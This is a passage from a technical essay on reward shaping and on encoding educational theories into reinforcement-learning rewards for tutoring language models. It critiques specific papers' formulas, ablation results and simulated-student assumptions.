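*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimate of progress as the potential and argues that errors in the estimate cannot change the best policy. However, the paper overlooks the need for a potential of 0 on the final state. Its test uses a process with three states, the last of them final, and a discount of 0.9. The best policy's return is 0.90 without shaping and a reported 0.71 with a potential of 1 in every state. With a potential of 0 on the final state, the return should be 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The extra 0.81 is the final state's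 discounted potential, 0.9² × 1. The best policy stayed the same because this extra amount happened to reward finishing. With a potential of −2 on the final state, going back and forth between the other two states forever would have been better than finishing.

A tutor's potential may also change during training, for instance if it comes from a student model that the designer keeps refitting. The theorem survives this if each step uses the potential that was current when the process left the old state and the one that was current when it arrived in the new state:

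F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s).

Bahrpeyma attributes this result to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). The proof is the same, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. The proof fails if a program stores old lessons and later updates only one of the two terms. Updating both is safer because the stored step then has an ordinary potential term again, but the learner's reward still changes slightly after every update.

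Shaping with a potential doesn't change the goal, but it affects learning in the same way as changing the learner's initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows this for programs that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from each action in each state. He compares a learner that receives F with one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amount at every step, because the first learner gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward and the second has the same two quantities built into its estimates for s′ and s. The tables always differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate.

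A potential is therefore an initial guess about how promising each situation is, which the tutor can revise with experience. A designer who believes that students learn most when they explain their own steps can use a potential to make the tutor favor such explanations at first, but the potential can't make it keep favoring them if the rewards don't support doing so. The potential is exactly equivalent to an initial guess when the tutor stores its value estimates in a table and the potential is fixed, but the equivalence need not hold for neural networks.

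### Learning progress as a potential

The most natural potential for a tutor is how well the student is doing. Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, use it to train teachers whose students are other machine-learning programs. In one experiment the teacher chooses where in a maze the student starts each practice run. The basic reward is −1 per step until the student's performance, m, reaches a threshold. To this they add learning progress, the change in performance from one step to the next:

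m(after) − m(before).

They treat the student's performance, m, as a potential and conclude that the best teaching policy stays the same. Their formula for learning progress, m(after) − m(before), omits the discount, so it matches the potential-based shaping theorem only if γ = 1. With a lower γ, learning progress exceeds the correct term by (1 − γ) × m(after) at every step. The teacher therefore also receives a small reward for the student's current level, which makes early progress worth more than late progress. With γ = 0.9, a jump in performance from 0 to 0.8 is worth 0.8 on the first step and 0.31 on the tenth.

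The end of the episode is a problem even without a discount. The episode ends when performance reaches the threshold, so the potential there is at least the threshold, not zero. The progress rewards add up to final performance minus initial performance. This doesn't change the best policy if every episode ends at the same level, but some may overshoot. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. One policy takes 10 steps on average and ends at 0.80, and another takes 10.1 and ends at 0.95. The first is better by 0.1 on time alone, but the second is better by 0.05 when learning progress is added.

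A designer may welcome these changes, and the reward worked well in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues measured the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns sooner or ends up performing better. In a four-room maze, the area was 26.5 with learning progress and 20.3 with the basic reward. In a robot arm task, it was 34.6 against 16.5. The comparison can't show whether learning progress helped by making training easier, as intended, or by changing the goal to one that favours early progress.

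For a human student, designers have to decide whether learning progress is the tutor's goal or only a guide. Without a discount, the changes in mastery over a lesson add up to the learning gain. If the final potential stays in the sum, the tutor's goal is that gain, and any error in the mastery estimate becomes an error in the goal. IntelliCode rewards rises in estimated mastery in this way. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the shaping rewards only guide the tutor towards some other reward, such as a test score, and errors in the estimate can't change which policy is best.

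Rewarding increases in mastery while ignoring decreases, which a designer might do to avoid punishing a tutor for a student's bad moments, recreates the problem with the bicycle. Suppose estimated mastery rises from 0.4 to 0.7, falls back to 0.4, and returns to 0.7 before the lesson ends. The tutor is rewarded for increases totaling 0.6, although estimated mastery rose by only 0.3 over the lesson.

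| Step | Increases only | All changes, no discount | Potential with discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Lesson ends | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total, discounted in the last column | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The tutor would receive 0.3, 0.3 and −0.4 for a student who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 once and stops. Only the reward for increases gives a higher total for the detour, and it adds another 0.3 for every further round of forgetting and relearning.

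Even if the student forgets nothing, the tutor can earn reward without teaching by asking questions whose answers are hard to predict. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, which started from a 50% chance of mastery, a correct answer has a probability of 0.575 and raises the estimate by 0.283, while a wrong answer lowers it by 0.382. The expected change is zero, but if the designer ignores the decreases, a question that teaches nothing earns an average of 0.575 × 0.283, or about 0.16.

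### When a potential has no effect at all

In group-relative training, which compares whole dialogues about the same problem, a correct potential term makes no difference, however good the potential is.

Suppose there is no discount and dialogue i earns reward rᵢ. The potential terms add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and Φ(end) is zero, so the dialogue's new reward is rᵢ − Φ(start). All the dialogues in the group start from the same problem with the same student, so Φ(start) is the same for each of them. Subtracting it from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so every update is the same as it would be without shaping.

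If adding a supposed potential term changes the updates in this kind of training, the term is doing more than guiding the tutor. The usual cause would be a nonzero final potential, but inconsistent discounting would have the same effect. If the program computes each term with γ = 0.9 and then sums the terms without discounting, every state between the first and the last adds −0.1 times its potential to the total. A dialogue that passes through ten such states with a potential of 0.5 loses an extra 0.5, which penalizes the tutor for long conversations in which the student is doing well.

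Potentials can still help if the program gives each turn its own credit. Suppose a turn's credit is the sum of all the rewards that follow it. With a potential Φ, a turn taken in state s gets credit r − Φ(s), where r is the final reward. Let Φ be the estimated chance that the student will solve the problem. In a successful dialogue (r = 1), a hint given when that chance was 0.9 gets a credit of 0.1, while one given when it was 0.3 gets 0.7. Under whole-dialogue credit, both hints would get the same credit.

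Rewards based on output length can either guide learning or change its goal. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate, after each token, how much text is still to come. They discuss using this estimate as a potential instead of penalising the length of the whole output, and leave experiments with reinforcement learning to future work. The potential could help a program learn which tokens lead to long answers, but on its own it can't make the best answer shorter. A designer who wants a briefer tutor needs the length penalty or another reward that scores short messages higher.

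### Speed, short training runs and neural networks

The theorem concerns which policies are best, whether or not training finds them. It does not cover how long training takes, and a potential can slow training down. Wiewiora warned of this in 2003, because starting values strongly affect how quickly a learner first finds a goal.

Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive training can be to an agent's initial value estimates, even when the best policy stays the same. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, and they used the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential, which should be the best guidance possible. When every estimate started at −1 or at 1, the agent still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. When the estimates started at 0, it learned quickly but took a while to settle, and starting at 0.01 worked better still.

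Small improvements can produce a negative shaping reward. When the potential Φ is positive, an improvement must exceed Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ for the shaping reward to be positive. If the potential is the student's mastery, this threshold is about 0.08 at a mastery of 0.7 and a discount of 0.9. A tutor that raises mastery from 0.70 to 0.75 receives 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.70 = −0.025. The long-run total is still correct, but early in training the tutor may learn to avoid the teaching that the potential was meant to encourage. The threshold grows with mastery, so the effect is worst for students who are close to full mastery.

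Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except in final states. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a neural network has to rock a car up a hill, only two of the constants they tried gave reliable solutions. In one version of the grid, some runs with the recommended constant learned very quickly, but others did not learn at all before training ended. The failed runs kept returning to places where earlier episodes had run out of time, because ending there had earned a large shaping reward. So shaping that preserves the best policy can still produce very different tutors by the end of a limited training run.

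The guarantee is still useful, especially when the guidance is poor. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a microwave. A small vision-language model labelled which of two images was closer to the goal, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those labels. In one condition they added the second model's score directly to the reward for success, and in another they used it as a potential. Using the score as a potential improved on the success reward alone on all five tasks. Adding it directly helped on two tasks but hindered learning on the other three, where training could settle on worse policies.

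They then replaced the vision-language model with a program whose error rate they could set. When every judgement was wrong, the potential pushed the arm away from the goal, and early learning tended to be slower than with no shaping. The arm still learned the task eventually, as the theorem predicts, but this required a learner that explored enough to discover that the guidance was wrong. A language-model tutor that samples eight conversations at a time, all in much the same style, may not explore that much.

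### Bonuses the tutor gets to keep

Few of the teaching terms described so far are potential differences. Scarlatos and colleagues' rubric makes up half of each message's score, and IntelliCode subtracts a penalty for each hint. Terms based on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development or George Pólya's stages of problem solving usually work the same way, adding reward each time a kind of teaching occurs.

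Putting the whole conversation into the state does not let the tutor keep such bonuses. The designer could then define the potential as 0.2 times the number of good questions so far, and without a discount, each good question would earn the tutor the intended bonus of 0.2. But the potential has to be zero when the lesson ends, so the last step subtracts all of these bonuses. A bonus that the tutor keeps is generally part of the goal. Bahrpeyma describes more general versions of this method, in which a bonus can depend on everything that has happened so far as long as the learner loses all of it by the end of the episode.

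Reward shaping for a tutor often should change the best policy. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded only the student's later success, telling the student the answer was an excellent policy. Potential-based shaping would have preserved that policy along with every other optimal one, and a good potential might have helped the tutor find it sooner. To get a tutor that withholds answers, a designer has to change the tutor's objective and decide how much weight to give the change. At 0.2 per good question and 1 for a solved problem, five good questions earn as much reward as a solution, even if the student learns nothing from them.

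## Writing a teaching theory into the reward, and what agreement with it proves

A designer who rewards a particular kind of teaching partly decides in advance how the trained tutor will teach. Many designers take that kind of teaching from an educational theory. If the tutor then teaches as the theory recommends, this may or may not be evidence for the theory, depending on how the theory entered the reward and what else the experiment measured.

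### Turning the zone of proximal development into a number

*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns Vygotsky's zone of proximal development into a formula. Its method, Unidirectional Cognitive Optimization, trains a small language model to tutor a larger, fixed one in mathematics. At every turn, a third model, the oracle, writes several correct replies the student could give and one hint at each of five levels of help.

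| Level | Help the tutor gives | Struggling student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An open question with no real hint | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1 | A general direction | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | The relevant concept or theorem | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Instructions for the next step | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 4 | A full solution to a similar problem | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The last two columns are an invented example of how likely each student is to reply correctly. The reward for the level of help takes four steps:

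1. For each hint, the program computes the probability p that the student model would write the correct reply after reading it.
2. It takes the level with the highest probability as its estimate of the student's ability.
3. It sets the target one level lower, so that the student has to struggle a little. If the best level is 0, the target is also 0.
4. A tutor message at the target level earns 0.5 + p/(1 + p). Any other message loses 0.2 for each level between it and the target.

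In the example, more help always makes a correct reply more likely, as one would usually expect, so both students do best at level 4 and get a target of 3. The strong student replies correctly to an open question alone 70% of the time, but the tutor receives a penalty of 0.6 for asking one and a reward of 0.96 for giving instructions for the next step. The formula can give students different targets only when some extra help makes a correct reply less likely. A rule that selected the least help with which a student usually succeeds would set level 3 for the struggling student and level 0 for the strong one.

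The other half of the reward is a progress term. Wei and colleagues define progress as a fall in the student's uncertainty from one turn to the next, but their formula leaves out the comparison with the previous turn. It averages two scores for the student's present state: its confidence in a correct reply, on a scale from −1 to 0, and the similarity between its actual reply and a correct one, minus 0.7. A student whose probability of the correct reply rises from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore gets a lower confidence score (−0.77) than one who was at 0.9 all along (−0.21). Training compares dialogues about the same problem with the same student, which removes much of this unfairness, but the term still rewards early confidence regardless of how the tutor produced it.

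The confidence score may also hardly vary. The printed formula sums log-probabilities over every token of the reply, so for a 20-token reply the score stays within 0.001 of −1 whether the student gives each token a probability of 0.8 or 0.9.

### What the definition leaves open

To get from Vygotsky's definition of the zone to a reward, Wei and colleagues had to settle several things that the definition does not:

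- **What varies.** The definition concerns which tasks a learner can do with help. UCO keeps the problem fixed and varies the help.
- **The order of the levels.** A solution to a similar problem counts as more help than instructions for the next step, though some students may find it harder to use.
- **The measure of ability.** UCO uses the probability of one particular correct reply, so a student who would put the same idea differently looks weaker.
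- **The place within the zone.** A zone is a range, but UCO rewards a single level.
- **The cost of a miss.** Too much help costs the same as too little, and every level of distance costs 0.2.
- **The weight of the theory.** Hitting the target is worth at least 0.5, while the progress term can never exceed 0.15.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* instead applies the zone of proximal development to the difficulty of the next exercise, not to the chatbot's help. A tutor could score well under one of these rewards and badly under the other, even though both could reasonably be described as based on Vygotsky's theory.

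An encoding can also leave out something essential to the theory. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, asked language models to plan five learning activities for a described student. Each activity involved five choices, such as how much support to give. An index scored each choice from −1 to 1 by how well it suited the student according to several theories, including Vygotsky's, and averaged the scores. They then fine-tuned a model on the highest-scoring choices. This was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the training target still came from theories expressed as numbers.

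On the 30 cases where the original plans had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. Thirty-one trained educators, who did not know what had changed, rated the original plans 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03. The index scores each activity separately, as if the student never changed, so the highest-scoring plan repeats the same choices five times. The fine-tuned model did this in every case, although the theories behind the index describe support that fades as the student learns. The new plans also came with generic descriptions, which may explain part of their lower ratings.

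UCO recalculates its target at every turn, so its reward can in principle adapt as a student improves. But if more help always raises the chance of a correct reply, the target stays at level 3.

### Results with each term removed

Wei and colleagues retrained their tutor without each half of the reward and tested it on 500 problems with a different student model.

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate (points) | Answer handover | Teaching-quality score |
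|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Both terms | 30.2 | 12.9% | 4.6 |
| Without the help-level term | 23.5 | 20.2% | 2.2 |
| Without the progress term | 28.6 | 15.6% | 4.1 |

The help-level term clearly mattered more than the progress term. Removing the progress term lowered success by 1.6 points, about as much as raising the penalty per level from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowered it by 1.5. The paper gives one figure for each setting, and the best setting in its search is also its main result, so the researchers seem to have tuned the reward on the test problems. The progress term's small effect could easily be noise.

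These measures overlap with the reward to different degrees. The teaching-quality score comes from a separate model, but that model also judges the style of the tutor's help, so a tutor trained to give graded hints has an advantage. The reward has no separate term for answer handover, but none of the five rewarded levels consists of giving the answer, so a fall in handover is close to what the help-level term rewards. The student's success rate is the most independent of the three, especially with a new student model, but it comes from the evaluation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues designed, in which the student can still see the conversation.

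Three teachers also compared each tutor's dialogues on 100 problems with GPT-4o's. They preferred UCO's dialogues to GPT-4o's 69% of the time, and those of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor 61% of the time. Their judgement is independent of the formula, but they rated the quality of the tutoring rather than what anyone learned from it, and they did not rate the versions with a term removed.

On another benchmark, UCO scored slightly lower than Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor on student outcomes (0.63 against 0.65) and slightly higher on teaching principles. Wei and colleagues explain the lower outcome score as a deliberate trade-off that better fits established educational principles. No result could count against the theory if lower student success is taken as faithfulness to it and higher success as support.

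The removal test shows that the help-level term changed the tutor in ways that helped these simulated students. But the benefit may not have come from matching help to the individual student, since a fixed preference for moderately detailed hints might have done as well. Retraining with a constant target, or with targets computed for a different student, would distinguish these explanations.

### Paying for reasoning, and prompting with Pólya

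In *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) apply educational ideas to the reasoning a tutor model writes before it replies, which the student never sees. Their system, PedagogicalRL-Thinking, extends Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method in two places.

One addition is a prompt that instructs the tutor to guide the student through Pólya's four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out, and look back. The other is a reward for the tutor's reasoning. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores it from 0 to 1 on four criteria: attention to the student's level and misconceptions, planning of the teaching, connections between concepts, and a focus on the student's understanding. These criteria do not mention Pólya. The full reward is

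success rate − 0.75 × (1 if a judge rejects the teaching, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (reasoning score − 0.6).

The success rate is the share of eight attempts that the student gets right after the conversation. Two further judges check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its teaching was unhelpful. The reasoning score can shift the reward by at most 0.3, which is equivalent to 2.4 of the eight attempts. Subtracting 0.6 does not affect training, because it lowers every reward in a group equally.

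| Tutor | Gain in success rate | Answer handover | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.281 | 0.180 | 0.730 |
| Ordinary prompt, reasoning reward | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.764 |
| Pólya prompt | 0.275 | 0.214 | 0.766 |
| Pólya prompt, reasoning reward | 0.294 | 0.172 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained, Pólya prompt | 0.390 | 0.110 | 0.820 |

A fifth trained condition, without visible reasoning, did far worse, but it also used a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

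With the ordinary prompt, the reasoning reward barely changed success or handover. The Pólya prompt alone made both slightly worse. Combining the two gave the best results, but only by small margins. If handover was scored once for each of the 500 test problems, the fall in handover from 0.214 to 0.172 is less than twice its standard error.

Two of the three measures use the same GPT-4o-mini judges as the reward, so improvement on them shows mainly that the tutor learned to score well with those judges. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to label more than 150,000 sentences with codes for teaching behaviour. Under the Pólya prompt, the share of sentences about mathematical problem solving rose from about 20% to 25%. The codes for mathematical problem solving cover understanding the problem, exploring strategies, carrying out procedures and reviewing the solution. These are nearly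 Pólya's four steps, so the increase shows that the tutor followed its prompt.

A separate multiple-choice benchmark is a better test of the theory, because it was not part of the reward. Scores on teachers' decision-making rose from 15.8% to between 53% and 55% in all four trained versions, and the tutor with neither the Pólya prompt nor the reasoning reward scored highest. The gain apparently came from training on tutoring dialogues, not from the added theory.

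### A reward that makes any rule optimal

A construction used in a proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general reason to discount this kind of agreement. For any deterministic policy, meaning a rule that names exactly one action for each state, the reward is 0 when the tutor follows the rule and −1 when it departs from it.

No policy can then earn more than 0 in total, because no single reward is above 0. A tutor that always follows the rule earns 0, so it is optimal. A tutor that departs from the rule three times in a lesson earns −3 without a discount, and still less than 0 with one.

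The argument holds whether the student learns quickly, forgets everything or ignores the tutor. A tutor trained well enough would follow the rule whether it was "give a hint after every mistake", its opposite, or something irrelevant like "state today's date after every mistake". When a reward encodes a theory in this way, a policy's agreement with the theory shows that the optimisation worked, but is no evidence that the theory is true.

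A tutor may still need some skill to earn the reward. UCO's target depends on the student model's probabilities, which the tutor never sees, so a tutor that usually hit the target would have learned to infer something about its student. This would not show that the target was a good one.

Most real rewards combine a theory with an outcome, so a learned policy's agreement with the theory can provide some evidence about teaching. Suppose the reward is the student's success rate, between 0 and 1, minus w for each departure from the theory. If w is above 1, no departure can raise the success rate enough to offset its penalty, so the outcome has no influence on whether the tutor follows the theory. If w is 0.05, a departure is worthwhile when it raises the success rate by more than 0.05. If the best policy still follows the theory everywhere, one departure can't gain more than 0.05 for this student,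 and two can't gain more than 0.10. A lower w makes these limits tighter, so agreement at a lower w is more informative about teaching.

By this standard, both systems above rely heavily on their theory terms. In Lee and colleagues' reward, teaching that a judge rejects is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than 0.75, or six of the eight attempts. In UCO, the difference between hitting and missing the target is at least 0.7 per turn, while the progress term can vary by only about 1.

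### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a trained tutor gives a lot of help at first and then withdraws it, as a theory of scaffolding recommends. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward term paid for it | Retrain without the term, or reward the opposite | The behaviour disappears or reverses |
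| A constraint left little else | Make random choices under the same constraint | Random choices fit the theory about as well |
| The starting model or simulated student already had it | Measure the tutor before training; retrain with other students | The behaviour was there from the start, or depends on the simulator |
| It raised an outcome that the reward measures independently | Train on that outcome alone, with several starting models and students | The behaviour appears anyway, and preventing it lowers the outcome |

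Rewarding the opposite of what a theory recommends is a stronger test than removing the theory from the reward. If a tutor's behaviour matches the theory when the reward contains it, and matches the opposite equally well when the reward contains that instead, the agreement comes from the reward. A later section covers removal tests in general.

It is easy to overlook that constraints can produce agreement with a teaching theory without any learning. In Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's audit of a leading model before any fine-tuning, the model's highest score, 0.37, was for choosing an approach suited to the subject. Random choices from the same menu would have scored 0.25, because the index approved of many of the options. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes a Python course in which every student had to solve at least two medium,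 two hard and two very hard problems in each module of typically 15 problems. Difficult problems in a sequence would therefore be little evidence of what the algorithm had learned.

Lee and colleagues' results illustrate the third explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 with the Pólya prompt beat their best trained tutor on all three measures without any of their training, which shows that a model can already have the recommended behaviour. It is a much larger model, so the result doesn't show that training was useless for the smaller one. The simulated student may also make tutors that follow the theory perform better, because its prompt tells it to let the teacher guide it to the correct understanding.

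Only the fourth explanation supports the theory itself, and only to the extent that the outcome reflects learning. EDUARDO, a language-model tutor described in a later section, made some teaching moves that no term in its reward function rewarded. This rules out the first explanation but not the third.

Another option is to add the theory to the reward as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and to give each turn its own credit. If the tutor still follows the theory after long training with enough exploration, the outcome probably supports it.

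Independent outcomes with real students are better still, but to test the theory, the comparison has to isolate it. The Python course randomly assigned 770 Taipei students to adaptive exercises or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The exam was separate from the reward, so this is good evidence for the system as a whole. But the comparison tested everything the adaptive algorithm did at once, and the researchers attribute nearly all of the gain to greater engagement, such as more time on the platform. A third group, with the same estimates of skill but a different target difficulty, would have tested the zone of proximal development more directly.

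### What rewards can't express, and what policies can't reveal

The 0/−1 construction works for any single deterministic policy, but some theories allow several policies. Suppose a theory allows a teacher to always use method A or always use method B, but not to mix them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the present state and action, can express this kind of preference.

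An example with two decisions shows why. Suppose the tutor chooses A or B in each half of a lesson, and the state records only which half it is. Let x be the extra reward from choosing A over B in the first half, and y the extra reward in the second, after any discount. "Always A" then earns x + y more than "always B", so both can be best only if x + y is zero.

- If x and y are both zero, all four combinations earn the same, so the mixtures are also best.
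- If x is positive, y is negative, and A followed by B beats both consistent policies.
- If x is negative, B followed by A beats them both.

The same holds in longer lessons. If A and B are both optimal in a given state, they lead to the same expected total reward, so a tutor can choose either one each time without reducing it. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes a random mixture the only optimal policy, so a designer who wants unpredictable switching between types of exercise can't get it from such a reward alone.

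A conversational tutor can avoid the problem within a lesson if its state is the whole dialogue. "B after A" and "B after B" are then different states, so the reward can penalise the first. The problem remains for anything the state leaves out, such as the method used last week.

Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In tutoring, the environments would be different kinds of student, so a reward that expresses a theory correctly for one kind may not do so for another.

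The reverse inference, from a policy to its reward, is even less certain. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, and any other reward has infinitely many equivalents, which can be produced by rescaling it or adding potential-based shaping terms. Abel and colleagues note that methods that infer a reward from behaviour can often narrow it down only to a class of equivalent rewards.

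Rewards with different purposes can also produce the same tutor. A tutor that gives a hint after every mistake may have learned from a penalty for doing anything else, a reward for test scores, or a reward for short lessons. Observing it with the same students won't show which reward it learned from. Retraining it under the same reward with students who don't benefit from hints would help distinguish them, because the penalty would still produce hints, while a reward for test scores would favour something else.

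### Reasons to build a theory in

There are still good reasons to put a theory in the reward. A theory can narrow the search. With five levels of help and ten turns, a tutor can choose among about 9.8 million sequences, but if a theory allows only two levels at each turn, 1,024 remain. Theory terms also distinguish between dialogues that end in the same way. In UCO, two failed dialogues can receive different scores, although a good hint still gets no credit of its own because UCO adds up its per-turn rewards before comparing dialogues. When Wei and colleagues kept their training method but replaced their reward with Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward, the tutor did worse on every measure.

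A theory can also supply evidence that the simulator lacks. If human students learn more when help fades but the simulated student does not, a reward based only on the simulated student's success won't train the tutor to fade its help, and adding a term for fading may correct this. The evidence for that term has to come from studies of people, because training with the simulator can't provide it. A review discussed in a later section found that systems constrained by theory did better with human learners.

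Finally, explicit reward terms let others see and dispute the designer's views about teaching. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors that teach by asking questions, scores dialogues on eight dimensions, including accuracy, answer handover, cognitive load and emotional support. A teacher who thinks emotional support counts for too much can object to its weight. A reward based only on test scores also reflects the designer's views, but they are harder to find because they lie in the choice of test, the simulated student and the length of the lesson.

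## Assumptions that enter through the simulated student

The best tutoring policy depends on both the reward and the simulated student. The reward sets the value of each outcome, and the student model determines which actions lead to it. A designer can therefore build a theory of learning into the student model, or leave one out, without changing the reward.

How a simulated student forgets can change which action is best, even when the reward stays the same. Suppose a lesson has time for one more exercise before a test, and the tutor gets 1 point for each word the student knows on the test. The tutor can teach a new word, which works 30% of the time, or review a word the student already knows. If the simulated student never forgets, teaching the new word adds 0.3 points on average and the review adds nothing. If the student has a 50% chance of forgetting the old word before the test, and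 a review prevents this, the review adds 0.5 points on average and is the better choice.

### A tutor for a student who never forgets

In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) deliberately left forgetting out of the simulation to see what kind of teaching would emerge. The simulated student has a mastery level from 0 to 3 for each concept, and this level never falls. At each step the tutor can teach, quiz or review. It loses 1 point per step, gains 1 for a correct quiz answer, loses 0.2 for a wrong one, and gains 500 for bringing every concept to level 3. The tutor learned with the SARSA algorithm, using a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, and tried a random action 10% of the time.

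After 2,000 practice lessons, the tutor brought the simulated student to full mastery in about 25 steps. A fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing took 37 steps, and so did choosing actions at random. Quizzes made up 36.1% of the trained tutor's actions when it saw only a summary of the student's progress, and 38.6% when it saw the student's level on every concept. Hallmark attributes the preference for quizzes to their immediate reward, and the smaller share of reviews to the student never forgetting.

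The argument about reviews is sound. If the student never forgets, a review that only protects old knowledge uses a step without advancing the student. With the discount of 0.9 used here, it also reduces the value of everything that follows by a tenth. The argument about quizzes is weaker. A correct answer only cancels the step penalty, so a quiz that doesn't advance the student still reduces the value of what follows by a tenth. The extra point can decide between actions that advance the student equally well, but it can't justify quizzing for its own sake.

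The results are poor evidence for either claim. About 30% of the trained tutor's actions were reviews, whereas a tutor that had learned to avoid them would have reviewed only when exploring, about 3% of the time. Either reviews raise mastery in this simulation, or training did not reach the best policy. The trained tutor's preference for quizzes was also small. It gave roughly one more per lesson than it would have if it had chosen every action equally often. It gave fewer quizzes per lesson than the baselines, about 9 or 10 compared with 12, because its lessons were shorter.

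The baseline results look wrong. The random and fixed-script baselines both averaged exactly 37.33 steps, with no variation between runs. Random choices should vary, and a fixed script in a simulation without chance should take the same whole number of steps every time, not 37.33. The two baselines would tie if every action worked equally well, but then no trained policy could beat them. The trained tutor's reported total reward of about 123 is also odd, because a lesson that reaches mastery in 25 steps should earn more than 470. An error in the code or the reporting seems likely, so even the 12-step saving is doubtful.

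Hallmark proposes a redesign that makes the simulated student forget, records the time since each concept was last practised, and rewards retention. Making all three changes at once would obscure which one mattered. Adding only forgetting, with the reward unchanged, would more cleanly test the student model's influence.

### Memory models and the spacing they produce

Vocabulary teaching provides better evidence, because researchers have derived policies from several models of memory and tested those policies on people. In the table, all words are assumed to be equally hard.

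| How the model treats a word | Policy | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Each study trial cuts the chance of an error by the same proportion | Cycle through the words, whatever the student answers | Equal gaps for every word |
| Either known or unknown, with no forgetting | Show the word with the shortest current run of correct answers | A missed word can return at once and repeat until it catches up |
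| Unknown, known for now or permanently known, with forgetting | Show the word most likely to become permanent | Depends on the parameters |

Under the one-element model in the second row, a correct answer seconds after a mistake counts as good evidence of learning, although a person may just be repeating what was on the screen. The model has no forgetting, so it also gives no reason to return to a word merely because time has passed. The model in the first row has no forgetting either, so its even spacing is a by-product.

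The last row is Atkinson's model, in which forgetting can make it worth waiting before studying a word again. Suppose the student has just studied a word that they can translate, and let q be the probability that they know it only for now. Studying it again immediately is worth a × q. If by some later trial a fraction f of such words has slipped back to unknown, studying it then is worth

q × [a + f × (b × c − a)].

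Waiting raises the value of study if b × c is greater than a, meaning that relearning a lost word makes it permanent more often than repeating a fresh one does. If a is greater, waiting lowers the value, and the same policy tends to return to the word sooner. So including forgetting in a student model doesn't guarantee spaced practice.

In experiments with human learners by Dear and colleagues in 1967 and Katsikopoulos and colleagues in 2001, policies based on the one-element model did no better than simple baselines. In 1969 Laubsch also found no significant advantage over random order for such a policy, but found one for a policy based on a model of gradual learning. That model did not include forgetting, so forgetting is not the only assumption that matters. Pavlik and Anderson later based a policy on a more detailed model of practice and forgetting, and it taught vocabulary better than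 one based on Atkinson's model.

### Testing a policy on several student models

If a designer derives a policy from a student model and then tests it on the same model, the test can't reveal that the model is wrong. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes simulating each policy with several student models instead. The matrix has a row for each policy and a column for each model, and each cell holds the predicted result. A policy that beats the alternatives under every model is a safer choice than one that wins only under the model used to derive it.

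In the example at the start of this section, teaching a new word scores 0.3 in both columns, while reviewing scores 0 without forgetting and 0.5 with it. The designer can see that the better action depends on whether students forget, and can then find out whether they do.

The method has also failed. The same researchers had compared several policies in a fractions tutor and found no significant differences. Students under a simple baseline policy completed about 48 problems on average, compared with 28 or fewer under the others, perhaps because the baseline's problems were quicker. So the researchers designed a policy that gave the quickest problems first and skipped those whose skills the student had probably mastered. Their student models predicted that it would beat the baseline by 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, with most predicting at least one point.

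In an experiment with 220 fourth and fifth graders, the new policy's students averaged 7.97 on the later test and the baseline's students averaged 8.12. The new policy's students gained slightly more over the first test, 1.55 points against 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

The researchers identified two likely reasons. First, the new students differed from those in the earlier data, and the models had predicted a much smaller advantage for students from one school district. Second, every model assumed that each problem would take as long as it had before. Earlier students had usually reached the "quick" problems after a lot of practice, and the new students took much longer when the policy put those problems first. Adding more models to the matrix can't expose this error if they all make the same assumption.

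### Language models that act as students

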